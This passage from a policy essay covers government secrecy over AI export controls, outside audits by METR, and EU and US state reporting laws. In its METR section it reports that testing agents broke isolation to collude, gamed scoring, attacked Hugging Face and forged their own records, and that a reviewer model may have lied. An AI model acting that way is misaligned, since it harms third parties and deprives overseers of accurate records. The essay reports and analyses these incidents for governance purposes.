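- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The first of these fits the order badly because it concerns spies from a short list of countries, while the order also shut out a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, called a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". But the firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services.

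It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The Harvard essay suggests that the government would probably respond by citing distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, taking away something close to the technology itself. The essay does not accept this argument, because the regulations do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it.

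The letter set out legal provisions, penalties and the procedure for applying for a licence. Nothing that reporters quoted from it would have helped an attacker. Keeping it private delayed the legal criticism by four days.

### What each side disclosed

| Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The order's existence, timing and reach, on the first evening; the jailbreak in outline that night and in more detail on 30 June |
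| Unnamed sources and leaked letters | Amazon's warning, the 90-minute demand, the legal provisions and the terms of the later letters |
| Officials speaking on the record | In late June, that the controls had eased; in July, which office assesses the risks of models |
| Nobody | The government's evidence, the full list of approved organisations and the standard the models had to meet |

The order was a shallow secret, in Pozen's terms, from the first evening, because Anthropic announced it. A company that kept quiet about the same letter could have made it a deep secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether any other AI developer has received such a letter and kept quiet.

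The Commerce Department at first declined to comment. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March, gave the fullest public account of the government's side in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

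Anthropic's account makes the flaw sound trivial. It wrote that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its faults, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried, some of them much weaker, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. But Anthropic had chosen her to read the report, which stayed private.

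Officials may have had better evidence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would be a much stronger reason to act, but the grounds for the suspicion were never made public, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. An analysis by ISACA, an association of technology auditors, concluded before the leak that outsiders could hardly know who was right. The leak did not settle the matter, because Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter.

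It is also unclear why Lutnick relented. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Lutnick wrote on 26 June only that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners. Anthropic described those partners as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but it is not clear from this why these hundred or so qualified and others did not.

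### OpenAI's restriction without an order

While the order on Anthropic's models was still in force, the government restricted OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, without sending a letter. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name, got access.

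OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. The company made the model generally available on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

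A request gives outsiders even less to examine than a private letter, because there is no legal provision for lawyers to check and no order for a customer who loses out to challenge in court. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain its cooperation, since Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order.

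### Can other developers learn anything from a private order?

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who hides his rules from the people who must follow them is not really making law. People cannot criticise a rule they cannot read or adjust their conduct to it. Fuller also considered it a failure to have no rules and decide each case as it comes.

Anthropic received its order, so Fuller's complaint applies mainly to other developers. Google, Meta or a new company could learn from the leak that the government might suddenly demand a licence, but not what would prompt the demand. The government may have objected to Fable 5's ability to find software flaws, but Anthropic's tests suggest that weaker models already on the market could find the same ones. An unnamed official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through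 the administration first. That statement gives developers part of a rule, but they cannot tell whether a model has reached "Mythos's level" without knowing which tests the government uses.

Another of Axios' sources, described as familiar with the government's thinking, blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A competitor might reasonably conclude that Anthropic's offence was arguing with officials. So the order probably did deter other companies, but they learned from it to cooperate with the White House and learned very little about which dangers to remove from a model. Publishing the letter on the first day would have made little difference, because Lutnick gave no reasons in it.

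### Safety measure or retaliation?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. In February and March the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When the Commerce order became known, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it and said the Pentagon had already thrown the company out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on any formal test or agreed threshold. It also argued that the government's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, also said he couldn't tell which it was.

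Some facts support the suspicion. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, pointed out that American and British reviewers had examined Fable 5 before its release. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

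But the warning came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor with no obvious reason to help the Pentagon punish the company. Officials restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks, and lifted the controls on Anthropic soon after it changed its safeguards. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. On balance, the episode looks more like a genuine security scare, made worse by mutual distrust, than a pretext for punishing Anthropic. That judgement rests largely on anonymous sources, though, and the government's evidence could overturn it.

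Judges could examine the Pentagon dispute more fully because the government had to file its reasons. In August a federal judge in San Francisco reviewed those reasons and wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "the record is slim". She found the measures illegal, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Both courts gave public reasons, but no court examined the Commerce letter in this way before Legion dropped its suit.

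### Speed, live weaknesses and business secrets

The best defence of a private letter is that it is fast. If officials believe that criminals can already get hacking help from a model with hundreds of millions of users, they can't spend months consulting the public on a rule. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, pointed to how quickly the department had resolved its concerns with Anthropic. The need for speed is a good reason to act without warning, but it doesn't explain why officials could not publish their reasons a week later, when the emergency had passed.

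Officials may have feared describing a weakness that attackers could still use. This was a real danger until the night of 12 June, about a day after Amazon reported the jailbreak, when the shutdown took Fable 5 offline and nobody outside Anthropic could use the jailbreak on it. Anthropic itself described the technique in a sentence that evening and gave a fuller account on 30 June, once it had built the new filter. Officials had good reason to keep the exact prompts private even then, since no filter is perfect, but they could have said how serious they thought the flaw was and how they had reached that judgment.

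Protecting the exporter's confidentiality was a weak reason for secrecy in this case, because Anthropic had announced the order itself and was asking for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Protecting informants is a stronger reason, because a company that expects officials to name it may not report the next flaw in a business partner's product. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government. Officials could protect an informant by leaving its name out of a published explanation, though in this case reporters had Amazon's name within about a day.

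If the evidence came from intelligence about China, even a careful summary might have revealed how the government obtained it. In that case, officials could have shown the evidence to a few legislators with clearance. Members of Congress proposed something like this within a week.

### Congress's questions and Kessler's answers

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the offices that prepared them. They asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to respond before the order. They also asked what would get the models restored, who would decide,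 and whether other developers had received such letters. They requested answers by 26 June and offered a classified meeting if necessary.

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not follow the same process as licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That answer fits the military-intelligence provision better than the one on emerging technology, because the 2018 act requires an interagency process for new controls on emerging technologies. The four House members had asked whether the department had followed that process.

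When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Amazon's warning, Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, and he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, the testing unit that officials had told to pause its public reports.

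The public knows CAISI's view of Fable 5 only through Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. They may have reached that view only after he sent it, or officials may have weighed other risks more heavily. CAISI's assessment could settle this, but no one outside the government can read it.

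Several members objected to the method as well as the decision. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Ami Bera, also a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. When Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He expected more rules on frontier models eventually, but for now he pointed to the June executive order.

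## Outside audits of AI companies and what the auditors may publish

Nobody outside the government has been able to check the evidence behind the June order on Anthropic's models. After its own emergency in July, OpenAI let outside researchers into its offices within three weeks to read the records, but it had a large say in which questions they could answer and what they could publish.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a target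 program. Some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 700 of these then joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the test calculated its scores. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

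### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted what it valued at about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six closely matched a general plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

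The agreement left out three questions that METR had planned to investigate: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the company's planned repairs. The period they could examine ended on 13 July, although OpenAI reported that agents went on to compromise its own infrastructure between then and 19 July.

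METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work without OpenAI's approval, but OpenAI could cut anything else that was not already public. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It nearly always cited intellectual property as the reason. METR stated at the top of the published report that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

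METR and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, METR's assessment had informed the company's own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope, so METR had not endorsed it. OpenAI had hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

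### How the auditors discovered what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 280 transcripts, which are logs of what an agent did and how it reasoned. The company had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators could not tell what the search had missed. But they also had a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and used the messages to check the transcripts.

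On the second visit they picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could match only three of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six, and its own larger check put the share that could be matched at roughly 30%. The transcripts therefore covered a minority of the attack, and METR wrote in its draft that it could be missing important events.

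OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, many of them new. It had selected these with a simple search similar to one METR had outlined. This time METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and linked six of the other seven to agents in the collection. The investigators also learned that agents had forged parts of the records of their own actions. The forgeries affected about 7% of the transcripts, and all those METR found were small experiments.

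This kind of check needs a separate record of the same events, so an auditor who sees only what the client has selected cannot do it. The investigators' freedom to describe the limits of their access probably helped too. METR had told OpenAI that it was willing to publish with the smaller collection if it could explain what was missing. OpenAI may have preferred supplying the transcripts to having that explanation published.

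The investigators could not question the internal research model that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either. Agents had also gained administrator access to a system that held the message board before OpenAI copied the board, so METR could not rule out that they had altered the messages, though it thought this unlikely.

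There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. This is a serious weakness, and no right to publish would fix it.

### Vouching for redactions, step by step

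METR does a different kind of audit when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its own models are safe enough. METR starts with that argument and looks for flaws in it. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low, but listed three significant and nine minor disagreements with the reasoning or evidence.

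Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. An outsider can vouch for redactions like these as follows:

1. The company gives the reviewer the full report and the public version, with every cut marked where it occurs.
2. The reviewer compares the two and confirms that the company made no unmarked cuts.
3. The reviewer checks each cut against the company's stated reason. Anthropic gave two, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that everything removed fell under one or the other.
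4. The reviewer weighs the harm that publishing the passage might do against its value to the public.
5. The reviewer asks whether any hidden passage affects the conclusions, or the reviewer's disagreements with them. If one does, the company should put a summary in its place.
6. The reviewer publishes the answers and discloses whether the company changed the review itself.

The fifth step made a difference in 2025. Part of METR's confidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model came from hidden estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train it. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had shared such an estimate. METR reported that this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only hidden material that mattered to its assessment. Readers therefore knew where they were relying on METR's word. METR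 could not verify the estimate directly and relied on Anthropic for it.

Comparing two versions of a report shows only what the company removed. To check for information that Anthropic had never written down, METR sent it a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned training that rewards or penalises a model for the reasoning it writes out, which might teach it to keep bad motives out of that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

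METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their answers would match. It had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one interview is weak evidence about a whole company.

### The deeper the access, the more the company cut

Since then METR has worked under several sets of terms.

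| Audit | What METR saw | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, checklist answers, other internal material, one interview | Review under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, talks with nine researchers | Could cut non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Some figures, some verbatim reasoning, training details |
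| Anthropic misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Could cut anything or veto publication | Nothing |
| Research speed-up at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Could cut non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October 2026 review had the worst formal terms for publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have stopped them publishing it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had read only the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight", so it may have contained little that Anthropic needed to hide.

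The November assessment, which measured how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D), went much deeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, on the grounds that the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

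METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen all of it were unsure how to read it. Outsiders have seen only a fraction of that evidence, so they can't settle the question and have to take the researchers' judgement largely on trust.

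### The case for keeping audits confidential

Companies have secrets that rivals would use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave this as one reason for granting METR "employee-like access" instead of publishing everything itself, and mentioned computing and training information as examples. If a company had to publish whatever an auditor saw, it would show the auditor less. Publishing the methods that speed up AI research could also be unsafe, because it could help every other developer speed up.

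The public has most reason to ask about the information that companies most want to protect. If AI is making AI research much faster, legislators and citizens need to know roughly how much faster, but the best evidence is likely to be what a competitor would most like to read. A company could publish a range or a general description of the trend without the methods behind it, and trade secrecy rarely justifies withholding the auditor's conclusion.

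Security is a stronger reason to withhold findings, at least for a while. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both teams found new vulnerabilities. Until the company fixed them, an attacker, or possibly a misbehaving agent, could use a full description to escape notice. Auditors with deep access are also targets. Earlier this year attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

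Confidentiality may also make staff more candid. An engineer who has seen a safety check fail will probably say so more readily in private than when a reporter might quote the conversation. METR called the OpenAI researchers it spoke to forthcoming, but nobody has compared what employees tell auditors under different publication rules. An auditor can still publish what employees revealed and protect them by leaving out their names.

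Private drafts give the company time to correct its own mistakes and the auditor's. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, after Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier problems in its report. This is good for safety, but readers of the final review learn less about how good the company's first report was. METR handled this better in March 2026 by publishing separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explaining how the reviews differed (METR, 2026).

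### Dependence, vetoes and comparison

Payment is the obvious threat to an auditor's independence, and METR has largely avoided it by refusing fees for this work. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

Auditors depend on companies for access, and METR can look inside OpenAI only when OpenAI invites it. In the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that it knew its work might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, which few auditors would do. But the admission also implies that OpenAI could influence the report without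 removing any text.

A veto can also make the published reviews unrepresentative. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and vetoes three of the critical ones. Readers then see six favourable reviews out of seven and conclude that auditors approve 86% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used its veto this way, but readers could not tell if it had, because an unannounced review is a deep secret in Pozen's sense. Companies could avoid this suspicion by announcing each audit when it starts.

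The choice of questions can mislead in the same way. METR's assurance that OpenAI had hidden nothing important applied only to the seven agreed questions. A reader who wanted to know whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its training had caused the behaviour, would find no redaction, because METR had never been allowed to investigate either question.

The public also cannot easily compare one company with another. METR gave similar checklists to OpenAI about GPT-5 and to Anthropic about Opus 4, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers. In OpenAI's case, METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions included further details and exact wording from the checklist, but had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. By contrast, AISI can publish scores from one set of hacking tasks for several companies' models.

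METR came closer to a comparison in a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. These terms are better than a veto, but a company could still look worse than another simply because it let METR disclose more.

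### What a public summary needs

Proposals for reform differ mainly on how much raw evidence to publish. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants companies to be legally required to publish agent traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. METR proposed in July that companies log incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported. The tiered reports that Brundage and colleagues recommend would make much less public than Delangue wants.

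Complete traces from the July attack would be risky to publish, because they contain working attack methods and may contain other people's credentials. An auditor can read them on the public's behalf, but the public then needs enough information to judge the auditor's work. At the least, a summary should include:

- The scope, including the dates covered, who chose the questions and which relevant questions the auditor could not pursue.
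- The access, including which records the auditor saw, who selected them, how complete they were and who paid.
- The conclusion in the auditor's own words, with the date of the models it concerns. METR's November review described models from July.
- Any disagreement between the auditor and the company that remained at the end, even if the auditor accepts the company's overall conclusion.
- A reason for each redaction, with a statement of whether the hidden material affects the conclusion.

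METR's Hugging Face report does well on scope and access but is weaker on its reasons for redaction. A reader cannot tell from "IP" whether a missing figure would help a rival build a better model or merely embarrass OpenAI. A sentence describing the kind of harm would usually be enough.

Occasionally even describing a redaction would reveal the secret. For such cases, METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording for each redaction, and if they failed on something important, METR could disclose in the statement at the top of the report that there was a gap. The public would not learn what was missing, but legislators or a regulator would know to ask for it.

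## European and state laws that send safety reports to regulators in confidence

METR could examine only what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to show it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish some safety information and to send more sensitive information to officials, who mostly have to keep it private. Defenders of this arrangement often argue that companies will admit more to a regulator if their customers and competitors won't hear about it.

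### What the EU's AI Office sees

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Most providers must document how they built and tested a model and give that documentation to the Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the material they trained it on.

The Act treats the most powerful models as posing a "systemic risk". Under Article 55, their providers must also test for that risk, reduce it, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out these duties in more detail. Signatories send the Office a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit risks, and a report on each model before its release. Their first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due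 within five days, and on a death within ten.

The public gets much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The article also protects inspections and legal proceedings. That could justify keeping an investigation confidential while it is under way, but it would be a poor reason to hide a fine once the case was over.

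Regulators can also keep parts of their tests secret from the companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs tests and cases under the Act, lets officials demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. This keeps the test questions from the developer, as classification does for the NSA's benchmark.

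Even with this access, the Office depends on choices that companies make themselves. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices that every developer would have to explain. The list would contain very little that could help an attacker.

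### Fines that the Commission need not announce

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, refusing to supply information, or supplying misleading information.

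Neither Article 101 nor the Commission's regulation requires the Commission to tell the public when it opens a case, closes one or imposes a fine. Article 101 provides only for informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main decisions, including the company's name and any penalty.

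The Commission can still publish AI Act decisions, and it probably would. Its regulation allows it to ask companies which parts of a decision contain business secrets, which is mainly useful for preparing a version for outsiders. A company that challenged its fine would also have to go to the EU courts, whose judgments are public. But if a company paid without going to court and the Commission didn't publicize the decision, other developers might never learn of the fine, in which case even the largest penalty would deter them no more than the secret fine in Becker's arithmetic.

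### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that she did not name the companies that had received requests.

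The companies' names became public in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their systems carried out cyberattacks. One case was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

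*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson later described the questions in more detail. Officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The public has not seen the answers to these questions.

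On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No formal case was publicly known to be open on 6 December.

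Opening one would not give investigators new ways to gather evidence. The Commission can already demand documents and test models, and in an emergency it can keep a model off the market before any case begins. A formal case starts the procedure that can end in a fine:

1. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings.
2. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
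3. The company can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents that the findings mention, without other parties' business secrets. Outside lawyers and experts whom it names in advance can usually read the full versions, but must not pass them on.
4. The Commission either fines the company or closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case later, for example if the company misled it.

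Officials who drop a formal case have to close it with a decision, which an informal inquiry doesn't require. Journalists and members of the European Parliament would then have a specific document to request, although the Commission could withhold it to protect commercial interests.

The Commission can also require the company to justify each claim of confidentiality and to supply a short public description of every passage it removes. If the company doesn't, officials may treat the passage as not confidential. They can override a valid claim when there is a stronger interest in disclosure, after giving at least a week's notice. METR had no comparable power when OpenAI gave "IP" as the reason for a cut.

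The outcome matters to other developers because it is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over internal tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

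The exemption fits the unreleased model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on general sale in July. If the Commission settled this question privately with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Europe's own developers would still not know which of their tests the law covers. The Commission could publish its reading of the exemption without revealing anything about how the agents broke in.

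### California's public promises and private reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model.

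A company may cut trade secrets and security details from these documents. It must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to file that text with anyone. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, under which a developer would write its own report and decide what to withhold. She suggests giving a regulator a confidential unredacted copy so that someone can check whether the public version is complete, and appointing someone to rule on disputed cuts.

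California's SB 53 requires AI developers to send two kinds of report in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. Large developers must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. The agency or the attorney general may choose to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

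From 2027, the agency must also produce an annual report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so readers could probably guess which one a detailed description concerned. Officials might therefore keep the report too vague for anyone to learn from it.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or report required information, making a false statement about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own framework. Even for the smallest company subject to the penalties, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue, so most of the deterrent has to come from publicity. Publicity is likely because the attorney general can collect penalties only through a civil action, and court cases are normally public.

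The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case yet. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published the framework. Nobody outside the government could check an incident report in the same way.

The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a duty to report. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in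 damage, from one incident. OpenAI's agents forged some of their records, but officials evidently did not think this met the standard for deception.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and is used to keeping their information confidential. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

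OpenAI's proposal, which Khan reprints, lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as sharing core requirements. The proposal also calls for a yearly independent audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, and the idea appears to come from the Illinois measure.

| Regime | What the public sees | What officials alone see | Are penalties public? |
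|---|---|---|---|
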